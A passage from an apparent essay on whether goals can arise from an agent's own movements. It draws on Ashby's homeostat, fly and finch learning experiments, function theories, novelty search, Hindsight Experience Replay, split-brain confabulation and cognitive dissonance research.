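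Ashby tested a single unit by reversing a connection so that its current pushed the magnet away from the centre. The first new switch position corrected this. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three useless positions before reaching one that worked.

In another test, Ashby tied two of the magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The magnets swung out of bounds, the switches stepped to new settings, and the machine became stable with the magnets tied. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again, so the new settings depended on the fibre even though nobody had designed them for it.

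The switches step through their positions in a fixed order, so someone who knew the wiring could predict every change. Yet the changes are blind, because the next position is the same whether or not it will help. This is another reason to treat blindness and statistical randomness as separate charges.

A much larger homeostat could have the same problem as the silent safe. If it had 100 units, each with an even chance of settling after any change, and all of them had to settle at once, it would need about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, trials. If each unit stayed settled once it had settled, about eight rounds would be enough. Ashby's later chapters therefore consider systems whose parts can become independent of one another for a time.

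### Flies in search of the controls

Fruit flies can solve a problem like the homeostat's. In experiments that Reinhard Wolf and Martin Heisenberg published in 1991, a fly hung from a meter inside a patterned drum and could turn the drum by moving. The experimenters decided which movement controlled the drum, and in which direction. Heisenberg, Wolf and Brembs (2001), in *Flexibility in a Single Behavioral Variable of Drosophila*, report that flies could hold the drum steady by twisting to one side, by changing their thrust, or by moving their abdomen or legs. A fly could not know in advance which would work. It tried them until one matched the drum's movement, and then used that one.

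The fly does not try its movements in a random order. It regained control in less than a fifth of a second when the experimenters switched control from thrust to twisting, but took several seconds when they switched it from twisting to thrust. Heisenberg and colleagues explain that evolution has predisposed flies to treat movement of the whole scene as their own turning, and so to try twisting first.

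A simple steering reflex could explain some of this, but not the behaviour of mutant flies that lack most of the brain's visual centres. These flies seem to detect how strongly the drum is moving but not its direction, so they cannot tell which way to correct. They still steadied the drum, even when the experimenters reversed the controls. Heisenberg and colleagues suggest that the flies continue any movement that brings things closer to the desired state and abandon any that makes them worse.

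This rule resembles the way a bacterium prolongs its better runs. Heisenberg and colleagues point out that it does not by itself produce lasting learning. In another experiment, flies did retain what they had learned. A computer divided the fly's range of twisting into left and right halves, and a beam heated the fly whenever it twisted into one of them. Within seconds the fly began to avoid twisting that way, and after a few minutes it continued to do so even with the heat switched off permanently. No sight or smell had marked the hot half. Evolution is also unlikely to have supplied this solution, because in nature a fly could not escape a hot area by turning continually to one side.

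The researchers also tested whether it matters that the fly controls the heat. In this version, the patterns on the drum showed which directions were hot. They recorded the sequence of patterns and heat that one fly received and replayed it to another fly, whose movements had no effect. Heisenberg and colleagues describe the replay as considerably less effective than training with control, while Brembs (2024), in *the speed or lack thereof of science*, says that the flies that received it formed no preference. Control helped according to both accounts, but the flies learned which patterns to avoid, not a new way of moving, so the twisting experiment is better evidence that selection can change movement itself.

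### Shifting a bird's song

Selection can also work on very small differences. An adult finch sings nearly the same song each time, but the pitch of each syllable varies slightly. In 2007 Evren Tumer and Michael Brainard had a computer measure the pitch of one syllable as a bird sang it. When the pitch fell on one side of a threshold, the computer played a burst of noise over the song. The birds shifted the syllable's pitch away from the range that set off the noise.

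As an invented example, suppose that a syllable's pitch varies around 2,000 hertz with a standard deviation of 20 hertz, and that an experimenter plays noise over every version above 2,000. The half that escape the noise have an average pitch of 1,984 hertz. If the bird recentres its singing on that pitch and varies as much as before, only about 21 per cent of its versions will set off the noise. The experimenter can then lower the threshold to 1,984 and repeat the process. After ten rounds the average would be about 1,840 hertz, eight standard deviations below where it began and lower than the bird would almost ever have sung by chance at the start.

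The shift depends on small steps. If the experimenter had started with a threshold of 1,900 hertz, only about one version in 3.5 million would have escaped the noise, leaving the bird with practically nothing to select. The shift also depends on how much the bird varies its song. *A hypothesis on improving foreign accents by optimizing variability in vocal learning* argues that too much variability prevents learning just as too little does, and applies the same idea to adults learning to pronounce a foreign language.

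The birds' brains produce at least some of this variation, so it is not just a failure to repeat the song exactly. In *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005) used drugs to silence a small region of the forebrain in young zebra finches. The birds' songs quickly became much less variable, and the effect was reversible. Cells in that region also fired very differently from one rendition of the song to the next. According to *Neural circuit-wide analysis of changes to gene expression during deafening-induced birdsong destabilization*, variability in adult song changes with social context, which suggests that the brain regulates it.

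The shift in pitch is unlikely to be a side effect of the noise making the birds sing less. *Undirected singing rate as a non-invasive tool for welfare monitoring* tested 26 zebra finches with 50-millisecond bursts of noise that depended on the pitch or length of a syllable. On the first day with noise, the birds sang on average 1.01 times as much as on the day before.

### What the infants retained

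The standard account of the mobile experiments is that infants find the mobile's movement rewarding, so the kicks that produce it become more common. Sloan and colleagues doubt this because a reward should have encouraged kicking, but the infants kicked less when the experimenter turned the mobile, and they kept kicking after the ribbons came off.

These findings count against the simplest version of the account, but they do not rule out selection. The infants may have preferred moving the mobile to watching it move. Their continued kicking could also fit selection, since trained animals often keep responding for a while after the rewards stop, and this phase lasted only 96 seconds on average.

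Sloan and colleagues prefer to describe the infant and the mobile as a single system that can shift abruptly into a more coordinated state. *Enactivism and Ecological Psychology* calls this approach "movement first", because the infant's sense of agency emerges from spontaneous activity. As evidence, Sloan and colleagues report that the velocities of the foot and the mobile had an average correlation of 0.73 with the ribbons attached, compared with 0.24 when the experimenter turned the mobile. But much of this increase must come from the apparatus, because the ribbons let the foot drive the mobile. The 0.73 also comes from the first minute on the ribbons, before the infants' kicking had increased, so it shows only that they had an opportunity to learn.

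Changes in the kicks themselves are better evidence. Before the experimenters attached the ribbons, the boy whose kicking suddenly sped up had made meandering movements lasting 3 to 11 seconds. About three minutes afterwards, he was making short, fast kicks, and each bout reliably turned the mobile about twice. This is what we would expect if he had retained the kicks that worked best. But he is only one infant, and short, fast kicks might also come from excitement. An experimenter could test this by making slow kicks turn the mobile further than fast ones. If infants then began to kick slowly, excitement would be a poor explanation.

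### Is the variation really blind?

People rarely try things at random. When a car won't start, a mechanic checks the battery before the brake lights, and even flies try twisting before other movements. Critics of Campbell conclude that much variation is not blind, especially in creative thought.

*The Principle of Blind Variation* accepts that many trials draw on knowledge but replies that this knowledge came from earlier trial and error. The mechanic checks the battery because she, or whoever taught her, has found flat batteries before. Simon likewise treats experience as a source of selectivity, since trying what worked on a similar problem shortens the search. The reply is plausible for the mechanic, but as a claim about all knowledge it is an assumption, because nobody can trace every informed guess back to blind ones. The paper also concedes the critics' point that the present guess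 is informed.

Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that the dispute has lasted for more than half a century partly because neither side defined its terms. He describes each idea by how likely a person is to think of it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person already knows about its usefulness. This separates the likelihood of trying something from knowledge of whether it will work. A fly is much more likely to try twisting than moving its abdomen, but it has no information about which of them the experimenter has connected to the drum, so its trials are still blind, even though they favour movements that usually work.

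Blindness is therefore a matter of degree. Campbell did not require trials to be equally likely or independent of one another, and he counted a systematic sweep as blind if nobody knew beforehand where it would succeed. An output-first theorist needs only this kind of blindness. In the twisting experiment, the fly's behaviour became organised toward a result it could not have foreseen when it first moved, whatever its other biases.

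### The first response

Selection can explain why a movement recurs but not why it first occurred. The law of effect could not make a cat more likely to pull the loop until the cat had pulled it once. A critic can therefore say that the first movement is still random and that everything later depends on it.

The infant did not make the first tethered kick because kicks turn mobiles, and the kick's success does not give it a purpose in retrospect. But if later kicks occur because earlier ones turned the mobile, then at most the first kick was merely random. Similarly, the first setting someone tries on the clicking safe is a guess, but guessing does not explain why the safe is open ten minutes later.

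Selection can also begin before a complicated act has ever occurred. Ashby mentions a circus bear that rode a bicycle. A trainer doesn't wait for the bear to do this by accident, but rewards small steps, such as approaching the bicycle, and then asks for a little more, as the experimenter does when lowering the threshold for the finch. By the time the bear first rides the bicycle, the trainer has been selecting its behaviour for a long time.

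Even the earliest movements come from a limited range. *Automated assessment of infant motor development to predict infant age* reports that the pattern and timing of infants' early kicks resemble those of mature walking, and that both may come from the same inborn programme. Single-celled animals also have a limited range of movements. Ashby quotes the biologist Herbert Jennings, who directed a stream of coloured particles at *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped pond creature that lives attached to a surface. It usually bent away first, then briefly reversed the water current it draws toward its mouth, and then contracted into its tube. If the particles kept coming, it eventually broke loose and swam off. Experience changed this behaviour, since a *Stentor* that had already gone through several of these responses contracted at once when the particles returned.

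These limits shorten the search, just as knowing that only three of a safe's dials matter would shorten the search for its combination. They can also prevent an animal from finding a solution. *Anti-instinctive Learning Behavior Revealed by Locomotion-Triggered Mild Heat Stress in Drosophila* notes that rewards and punishments cannot modify every behaviour. The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland reported in 1961 that a raccoon they were rewarding for dropping coins into a box began rubbing the coins together instead, as raccoons do with food, even though this delayed its meal.

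A critic might argue that an inherited repertoire is itself a prior goal, and the objection has some merit. *Stentor*'s bending probably has a biological purpose in Millikan's sense, if it helped the animal's ancestors get rid of irritants. Its first response to the particles is then already purposive, so it isn't random, though for a different reason. But a purpose of that kind covers only the sorts of problems the ancestors faced. An infant's kicks may have the inherited purpose of preparing its legs for walking, and its first kick with the ribbon attached would still not have the purpose of moving the mobile.

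Natural selection, which produced the animal's repertoire of movements, also had to start from undirected variation. This supports the claim that a process can begin without goals and produce them. But it does not show that an individual animal can begin without goals, because mutation is not something an animal does.

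## Whether the standard of correction is a prior goal in disguise

A critic can accept everything about feedback and selection and still object to output-first cognition. Steering needs a set point, and selection needs something that makes some outcomes count as successes. A torpedo can correct its heading only if it has a heading to correct toward, and the finch in the pitch experiment changed its song because an experimenter had chosen which pitches would set off the noise. The critic says that any such standard is a goal, so a goal came before the movement.

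### A wider meaning of "goal"

"Goal" has a wider meaning in this rejoinder than in the original argument, where it meant something the agent had in mind before moving. Here it covers any standard that exists before the act, including the level at which the float in Ducasse's water tank shuts the valve.

On either meaning of "goal", the original argument fails to show that an infant's first kick is random. On the wide meaning, an infant who is born preferring some outcomes to others already has goals, so the premise that she has none when she first kicks is false. On the narrow meaning, she may well have none, but the need for a set point doesn't show that anybody must have a result in mind.

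The rejoinder could still show that if a system needs a standard before it can learn from its movements, it can't get every goal from its own output. How much this matters depends on what such standards are and where they come from.

### Purpose as a reference signal

Powers would accept the rejoinder. In his theory, a purpose is a reference signal, an internal set point for something the system perceives. He thinks many everyday words refer to such signals and differ mainly in the confidence they express. We "intend" an outcome when we expect to bring it about, "aim" for it when something might go wrong, and "hope" for it when our confidence is low.

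A reference signal need not be conscious, so Powers can hold that purposes come before corrections without claiming that anyone is aware of them. He suspects that all behaviour involves such signals, though he expects someone to suggest hiccups as a counterexample. Effects that a system does not perceive and compare with a reference are side effects.

On this view, when the infant first kicks with her leg tethered to the mobile, she turns it as a side effect. If she later acquires a reference signal for the mobile's movement, she gains that goal after the kick that first moved the mobile but before the kicks that the goal controls. An output-first theorist can accept this order but still needs to explain why the infant acquired the signal.

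One purpose can serve another, as in Gozli and Dolcini's hierarchy of goals, but the chain has to end somewhere. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, describe a similar chain in theories of learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise a numerical reward that an engineer supplies. Some theories of animal motivation instead derive rewards from the body's set points, such as its normal temperature, and attribute the set points to evolution. Hamidi and Deacon call this a regress, because evolution requires creatures that already survive and reproduce.

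### Standards from past consequences

Larry Wright's 1973 article "Functions" shows how a standard can come from the past without anyone having intended it. On his account, a thing's function is to do *Z* if it is there because it does *Z* and *Z* is a consequence of its being there. Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise doesn't explain why animals have them.

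Wright's formula assigns functions to things that have none. In 1976 Christopher Boorse described a scientist who notices a leak in a hose but passes out from the escaping gas before he can mend it. The leak persists because it releases gas, so by Wright's formula, releasing gas is its function. Millikan and Karen Neander exclude such cases by requiring a history of selection, which the leak lacks. For Neander, a heart's function is whatever ancestral hearts did that led natural selection to favour them.

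These accounts also explain failure. A heart that cannot pump is still supposed to pump, because of what earlier hearts did. The critic is right that this standard existed before the act, but it consists only of past events, in which some hearts pumped well and the animals that had them left more descendants. It is hard to say whose goal this was. It was not evolution's, because, as Hamidi and Deacon point out, evolution has no ends of its own.

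A creature with no history is a problem for these accounts. In 1987 Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turning it into an exact physical copy of him. On these accounts, the copy's heart has no function and its blinking has no biological purpose, because it has no ancestors. Millikan had already accepted this conclusion in 1984 about a similar accidental double. But the copy would blink more in a dust storm, just as Davidson would, and this would protect its eyes. Frankfurt's test is whether behaviour adjusts to offset interference, and by that test the copy's blinking could be purposive from the first minute.

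Nobody will meet such a copy, but new traits raise the same problem. Suppose a mutation gives one frog a stickier tongue. On a selected-effect account, the stickiness has no function until it has helped some frogs leave more descendants, so the trait exists before its purpose does.

Justin Garson and others extend such accounts to selection within a single lifetime, so the copy could acquire purposes by learning. For instance, it might press a button again because pressing had brought water. A history of selection may explain why an outcome counts as a success, but the copy can learn this way only if something in its body already makes it repeat what brings water, before it has any such history.

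### Standards from keeping a system going

Barandiaran and Rama look for the standard in how a system works now. Unlike a rock, which lasts without doing anything, a living body lasts only if its parts keep one another going. The heart's function is to pump because the lungs, liver and other organs depend on its pumping, just as it depends on them. Davidson's copy meets this condition as soon as it exists.

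They think behaviour can maintain itself in a similar way, since a habit leads to behaviour that strengthens the habit. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but a web of habits that depend on one another can do well or badly as a whole. This gives the animal a standard for its behaviour as well as for its body.

Within such a web, Barandiaran and Rama treat particular goals as temporary attractors, states that a system tends toward from various starting points. They imagine a ball rolling on an elastic blanket. The ball's weight stretches the blanket, which changes where the ball rolls next. An observer could calculate where the ball will settle, but that low point did not exist before the ball and its movement. The agent is more than the ball, because it also helps shape the blanket. If goals form in this way, a movement can help create the goal that then guides it, which is very close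 to output-first cognition.

Attractors alone would make far too many things purposive. Every system ends up in some state, so no system could ever fail, and the main goal of every living thing would be to die. Barandiaran and Rama therefore add three requirements:

- The goal must begin to shape the behaviour, though this may happen gradually.
- The agent must be able to compensate for disturbances or switch to another method.
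- Success or failure must affect what happens next. After success the agent moves on, and after failure it tries again in a way that takes account of the goal, or turns to another goal that makes sense.

A faulty washing machine that repeats the same programme for ever fails the last requirement.

Barandiaran and Rama apply these requirements to an experiment that Jean Piaget made famous. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it there each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a few seconds' delay, the infant often searches in A again. They explain this as a conflict between two attractors, the habit of going to A and the memory of seeing the toy go into B.

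The infant seems to be wrong by her own standard as well as the adult's. Infants look more at the people around them just after they search in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find the toy there. When experimenters moved a box while infants were on their way to it, the infants changed course. But Barandiaran and Rama found few records of what infants do immediately after failing, apart from psychologists' reports that some go straight on to B. There is therefore little evidence for the third requirement, which best distinguishes a goal from a place where behaviour happens to stop.

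A candle flame is a harder case, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it. Hamidi and Deacon deny that a flame is an agent, since it uses up what sustains it as fast as it can. They contrast it with a hypothetical structure called an autogen, in which two chemical processes restrain each other. One produces catalysts, and the other builds a container that holds them together. If the container breaks, the catalysts help to rebuild it. Bacteria in a sealed dish also use up their food and die, so this cannot be all that separates a flame from an agent. A better contrast is that an autogen rebuilds its own parts, while a flame does not replace its wick.

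The self-maintenance account may also exclude too much. Barandiaran and Rama deny that artefacts have goals of their own, so a torpedo's pursuit of a ship is not teleological in their sense, although it passes the disturbance test. Pacific salmon are a harder case. They struggle upriver past obstacles, spawn and die, and it is hard to see how this maintains a salmon's body or its habits. Nahas proposes that agents pursue a way of life across a whole life cycle, which would include spawning. Selected-effect accounts also accommodate the salmon easily.

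A critic can reply that self-maintenance is the prior goal, since Barandiaran and Rama put it at the top of their hierarchy of goals. But this goal, like the wish to find something interesting on a walk home, is too vague to specify a particular movement.

### Novelty search

Computer scientists have tried removing the target from the standard. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm scores each candidate by how close it comes to an objective, then copies the best ones with small random changes. Novelty search, first published in 2008 and described in *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011), instead scores candidates by how much they differ from earlier ones. Lehman and Stanley used it to evolve neural networks that control simulated robots.

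1. Run each robot and record a description of its behaviour, such as where it stops.
2. Find the *k* most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past behaviours.
3. Calculate the average difference from them, which is the robot's novelty score.
4. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Copy the networks with the highest scores, make random changes to the copies, and repeat.

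The novelty of a behaviour *x* is

ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are the *k* most similar behaviours and dist measures how different two behaviours are. In the maze experiments, it was the square of the distance between two robots' final positions. As an illustration, let *k* be 2. A robot that stops 1 unit and 3 units from its nearest predecessors scores (1 + 9)/2 = 5, while one that stops 10 and 20 units away scores (100 + 400)/2 = 250. If later robots crowd into the second spot, stopping there will soon earn almost nothing.

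Ignoring the objective can help when reaching it requires first moving away from it. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together. Their mazes had dead ends close to the exit, where a robot could score well for closeness but get stuck. They ran each method, including one that gave the networks random scores, 40 times on each maze.

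| What the score rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with about 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness. Novelty search also did better with a two-legged robot. The best walkers it evolved averaged 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres when the score rewarded distance.

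Novelty search did far better than random scoring in the hard maze, so a search without a target need not be random. Rewarding progress toward the exit did no better than random scoring.

However, the exit still played some part in the experiment. The robots had sensors that showed its direction, and the researchers checked whether each robot had reached it so that they knew when to stop. The walls also helped novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could earn high scores by wandering off in new directions, and novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for the search that rewarded closeness to the exit.

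*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining* (2012) describes how visitors to a website called Picbreeder evolved a picture of a skull in 74 generations by choosing among pictures. When Woolley and Stanley made the skull the objective of the same evolutionary algorithm, it failed to reproduce the picture in 20 attempts of 30,000 generations each. This is evidence against needing a final target, but not against needing any goal, because the visitors could choose what they liked at every step.

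### Is "be different" a goal?

Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, present exploration without an objective as an alternative to both following objectives and wandering aimlessly. But novelty search maximises a novelty score, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) calls this its goal. People also chose that standard before any robot moved. Hamidi and Deacon similarly object that rewarding learning programs for curiosity replaces one human-designed objective with another.

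"Be different" is an unusual goal, though, because it pushes a search away from wherever it has been rather than toward one place. The same final position can count as a success at first and a failure later. The rule is a standard of correction, but it doesn't specify the exit of the maze or any other target that would satisfy it permanently.

Knowledge of the target can re-enter the search through the way behaviour is described. Lehman and Stanley described each robot by its final position because they cared about reaching a location. When they used only its distance from the exit, robots in different parts of the maze could look identical, and the search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. Recording only which of 16 squares a robot stopped in was less harmful, as the search still worked but took about three times as many trials. Recording 200 positions along the route instead of one made no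 significant difference.

The description needs to distinguish behaviours that lead to different places. If it counted only left turns, a robot could keep scoring as novel by spinning in a corner. Whoever chooses the description therefore needs some idea of which differences are worth noticing. That choice affects what the robots are likely to find, but it does not specify where they should go.

*Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning* (2025) uses novelty as the only measure of success, but compares behaviours in a learned representation. The method then sorts its discoveries into groups for a user to examine. Learning the representation reduces the need to choose a description by hand, but the representation still determines which behaviours count as alike.

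Other recent work suggests that novelty should be combined with a second criterion. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) warns of the "noisy TV" problem, in which a system mistakes noise for novelty. A screen of static never shows the same picture twice, so it could hold such a system's attention indefinitely. Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024 that an open-ended system should produce things that are learnable as well as novel. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts their definition but acknowledges that observers may disagree about what is novel. For problems that have an objective, *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* combines novelty and performance in one score.

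It may be impossible to write a complete standard for open-ended search in advance. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) argues that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure defined beforehand. If so, a fixed novelty score would eventually miss some new behaviour. That would limit novelty search, but it would also mean that a system could produce kinds of behaviour that its original standard did not cover.

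Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes replacing rewards with competition among programs for a limited supply of computational energy. Programs that run out would dissolve. Zare admits that the energy rule is still a designed selection criterion, though it measures a program's viability rather than its success at an assigned task. The proposal is theoretical, so it does not show that such a system would develop interesting goals. But it illustrates how hard it is to remove every standard, because some rule still has to determine which programs last.

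### The version that survives

The critic is right that a system cannot get all its standards from its own output. Consequences can improve later behaviour only if something makes the system respond differently to different outcomes. Without that, the maze runs with random scores sometimes reached the exit by luck, but they could not favour the changes that led closer to it or somewhere new.

This defeats the claim that a system could begin with no standard at all and still learn goals, but it leaves open the more modest claim that particular goals come from what the system does. An infant might be born with a liking for making things move, but a rattle would satisfy that liking as well as a mobile. She could acquire the goal of turning this mobile only because somebody tied a ribbon from it to her foot and she kicked.

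The standard also need not exist before the first movement. It only has to be in place when the consequences of a movement begin to affect what the system does next. An experimenter could listen to a finch's first song before deciding which pitches to cover with noise, and later songs could still shift. The first song would already be a recognisable tune, even though no one had chosen the standard yet.

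## Goals assigned after the act

If particular goals come from what a system does, something has to turn a record of what happened into a goal. The quickest way is to look back at a movement and call its result the goal. A critic will say this is cheating, because every movement then achieves its goal, just as a marksman who paints the target around his bullet hole always hits the bull's-eye, however badly he shoots.

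Suppose a marksman fires blindly at a barn wall divided into 100 equal squares. If the shot hits the wall, it has a 1 in 100 chance of landing in a square chosen beforehand. If he instead paints the target on whichever square the shot landed in, he is certain to have hit it, so the hit is no evidence of aim. A goal assigned to an act after it is done is likewise no evidence that the act was aimed at anything. Every movement has some result, so even a spasm can be assigned a goal this way.

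The critic is right about the first shot, which came before the paint. But suppose the marksman fires three more times and hits the painted square each time. If he were firing blindly, he would do that about once in a million attempts. The square was already there when he fired these three shots, so it could have affected where he aimed.

### A missed reach stored as a success

In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) present a machine learning method that assigns goals after the act. They wanted robots to learn from a reward that signals only complete success and, like Simon's silent safe, gives no sign of partial progress. They compare the robot to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The player can still learn from the miss, because the same shot would have succeeded if the net had stood further to the right.

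Suppose an arm starts at 0 on a line and moves one unit at a time. Its goal is A, at position 5. It makes three moves to the right and stops at position 3, which we call B. Each move earns a reward of −1, or 0 if it ends at the goal.

| Move | Reward with A as the goal | Reward with B as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | −1 | −1 |
| From 1 to 2 | −1 | −1 |
| From 2 to 3 | −1 | 0 |

The program stores the attempt both ways. With A as the goal, every move earned the same reward, so the program can't tell from the rewards which moves were useful. With B as the goal, it can learn from them that an arm at 2 can reach 3 by moving right. The program's neural network takes both the goal and the arm's position as inputs, so it may use what it learned to move an arm from 4 to 5, even if the arm has never been there.

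The relabelling does not falsify anything the program needs to learn. As Andrychowicz and colleagues note, the goal affects which moves the arm makes but not where each move leads. Three moves to the right take the arm from 0 to 3 whatever it was supposed to reach. The arm had not been trying to reach B, but the method doesn't require it to have been.

The first test of hindsight replay was a puzzle with a row of switches, in which each move flips one switch and the program must produce a randomly chosen pattern. A standard learning program could solve it with up to 13 switches, which have 8,192 possible patterns. With hindsight replay, the program could solve it with 50 switches, which have about a quadrillion.

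The researchers then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box across a table, to hit a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and to lift a box to a point in the air. The learning program solved none of these tasks without hindsight replay and all three almost perfectly with it, although half the training attempts at lifting began with the box already in the robot's grip. On a physical robot, the lifting program succeeded in 2 of 5 trials. After the researchers retrained it to cope with small errors in the box's apparent position, it succeeded in 5 of 5.

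Hindsight Experience Replay compared several ways of choosing goals after the act. The best version relabelled each move with positions that the object reached later in the same attempt, as if those had been the goals. The method worked much less well with positions from anywhere in the training history, because most of those positions carry little information about where the move led.

This is good evidence that after-the-fact goals can improve later behaviour, but weak evidence for output-first cognition. The researchers defined a goal in advance as a position for the box or puck, and supplied a rule for identifying the goal that any state of the world achieved. An attempt therefore could not give the robot a new kind of goal, such as stacking boxes. The robot also had a goal at the start of every attempt, and reaching B by accident did not make it seek B again unless somebody set B as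 its target.

### Pressing first and using the results later

A program that begins without a target for its movements is closer to the output-first view. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (Xu, 2026) describes tests of a small program based on non-axiomatic logic. This is a form of reasoning for machines with limited knowledge and computing time, and it treats every belief as open to revision. For its first 80 cycles, the program tries both pressing a button and not pressing it, as a babbling infant tries out sounds. In one test, food arrives when the program presses the button while a light is on.

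The program gives each belief a frequency and a confidence. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief, and the confidence is *w*/(*w* + 1), where *w* is the amount of evidence. If food follows every press, one press gives a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5, while nine presses raise the confidence to 0.9. For the next 80 cycles, the program works backwards from the goal of getting food. Pressing under the light brings food and the light is on, so the program adopts pressing as a goal and presses.

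The later presses therefore have a purpose that the earlier ones lacked, and the program derived it from the results of those earlier presses. In another test, Xu delivered food only if the program did not press the button, and after the same period of babbling, the program did not press it. But Xu gave the program the goal of food as an input, and does not model in detail how a system acquires its motives.

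Xu also shows how a system can go wrong by inferring a purpose from whatever usually follows an act. Suppose 90 per cent of presses are followed by no injury. A program with "no injury" as its goal may press as a result, even if doing nothing would be just as safe. Xu's program avoids this mistake by comparing what happens when it presses with what happens when it doesn't. The same comparison would help anyone trying to work out what a past act was for.

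### Explanations that come too late

People often explain their own acts confidently even when they cannot know the cause. The clearest examples come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient two pictures at once. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw, and his right hemisphere saw a snowy scene. When they asked him to choose related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. He explained that the claw went with the chicken and you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

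Gazzaniga also described a patient who got up and began to leave after the word "walk" was shown only to his right hemisphere. Asked where he was going, he said he was going to get a Coke. This is a clear case of a goal assigned after the act, since the half of his brain that produced speech had no access to the instruction.

The acts in such demonstrations were not aimless. The left hand probably chose the shovel because it went with the snow. The demonstrations show that a person can sincerely report a goal that did not produce the act, but they involve very few patients, with unusual brains, so they don't show how often people with intact brains do the same.

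Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found something similar in ordinary people, which they called choice blindness. In their 2005 study, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants to explain their choice. Participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. Some justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

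The same group later found that the false choices had lasting effects. In a 2018 study, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the experimenters secretly reversed some of the answers. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. A week later, their opinions had shifted toward the altered answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had also given arguments for them. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results.

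The basic effect has been replicated across several kinds of choice, though the proportion of swaps that people notice varies considerably. The political study is the most relevant because the invented reasons seem to have changed people's later opinions. But an opinion on a questionnaire is not a goal, and the study did not show that anyone campaigned or voted differently.

### Learning what one wants from what one has done

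The psychologist Daryl Bem set out his self-perception theory in the 1960s and early 1970s. He proposed that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. When their inner feelings are weak or unclear, they are in much the same position as somebody watching them.

Bem was reinterpreting an experiment by Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith. In 1959 they had students spend an hour on dull tasks such as turning pegs, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to +5, students paid $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35 on average, and those paid $20 rated them at −0.05. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs and actions conflict. A student with only $1 to justify the lie could relieve it by deciding that the tasks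 weren't so bad.

Bem thought the students' attitudes could be explained without discomfort. An observer who hears a student praise a task for $20 learns little about the student's opinion of it, but may take praise given for only $1 as sincere. The student may judge his own attitude in the same way. When Bem described the experiment to other people, they guessed that the students paid $1 liked the task more than those paid $20. This shows that the inference is natural, but not that the students made it.

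In later experiments of this type, researchers usually asked students to write in favour of something they opposed, and varied how free they felt to refuse. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the largest such experiment, with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In most laboratories, the topic was a rise in tuition fees. One group wrote in favour of the rise after being reminded that they could refuse. A second group was simply told to do so, and a third freely wrote about other policies. Most participants had rated the proposal at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how far their attitudes moved.

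| Group | Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | Shift toward the proposal (9-point scale) | Felt conflicted (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote in favour, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 1.00 | 2.61 |
| Wrote in favour, on instruction | 4.44 | 0.97 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 0.47 | 1.89 |

People who wrote in favour of the proposal shifted toward it about half a point more than people who wrote about something else. Feeling free to refuse made almost no difference, although decades of research had treated free choice as essential. The 1983 experiment that Vaidis and colleagues based theirs on had found a very large effect of choice, but it had only ten people in each group.

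*From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, a commentary on the replication, defends the role of choice. It reanalyses the data and reports that people who argued for the proposal changed their attitudes only if they said they had felt very free. This is weaker evidence than the original comparison because the experimenters could not randomly assign people to feel free. Students who were already coming to favour the proposal may have felt less pressure. Members of the replication team responded in *When Replication Fails*, which also criticises much of the wider research on dissonance for using too few participants.

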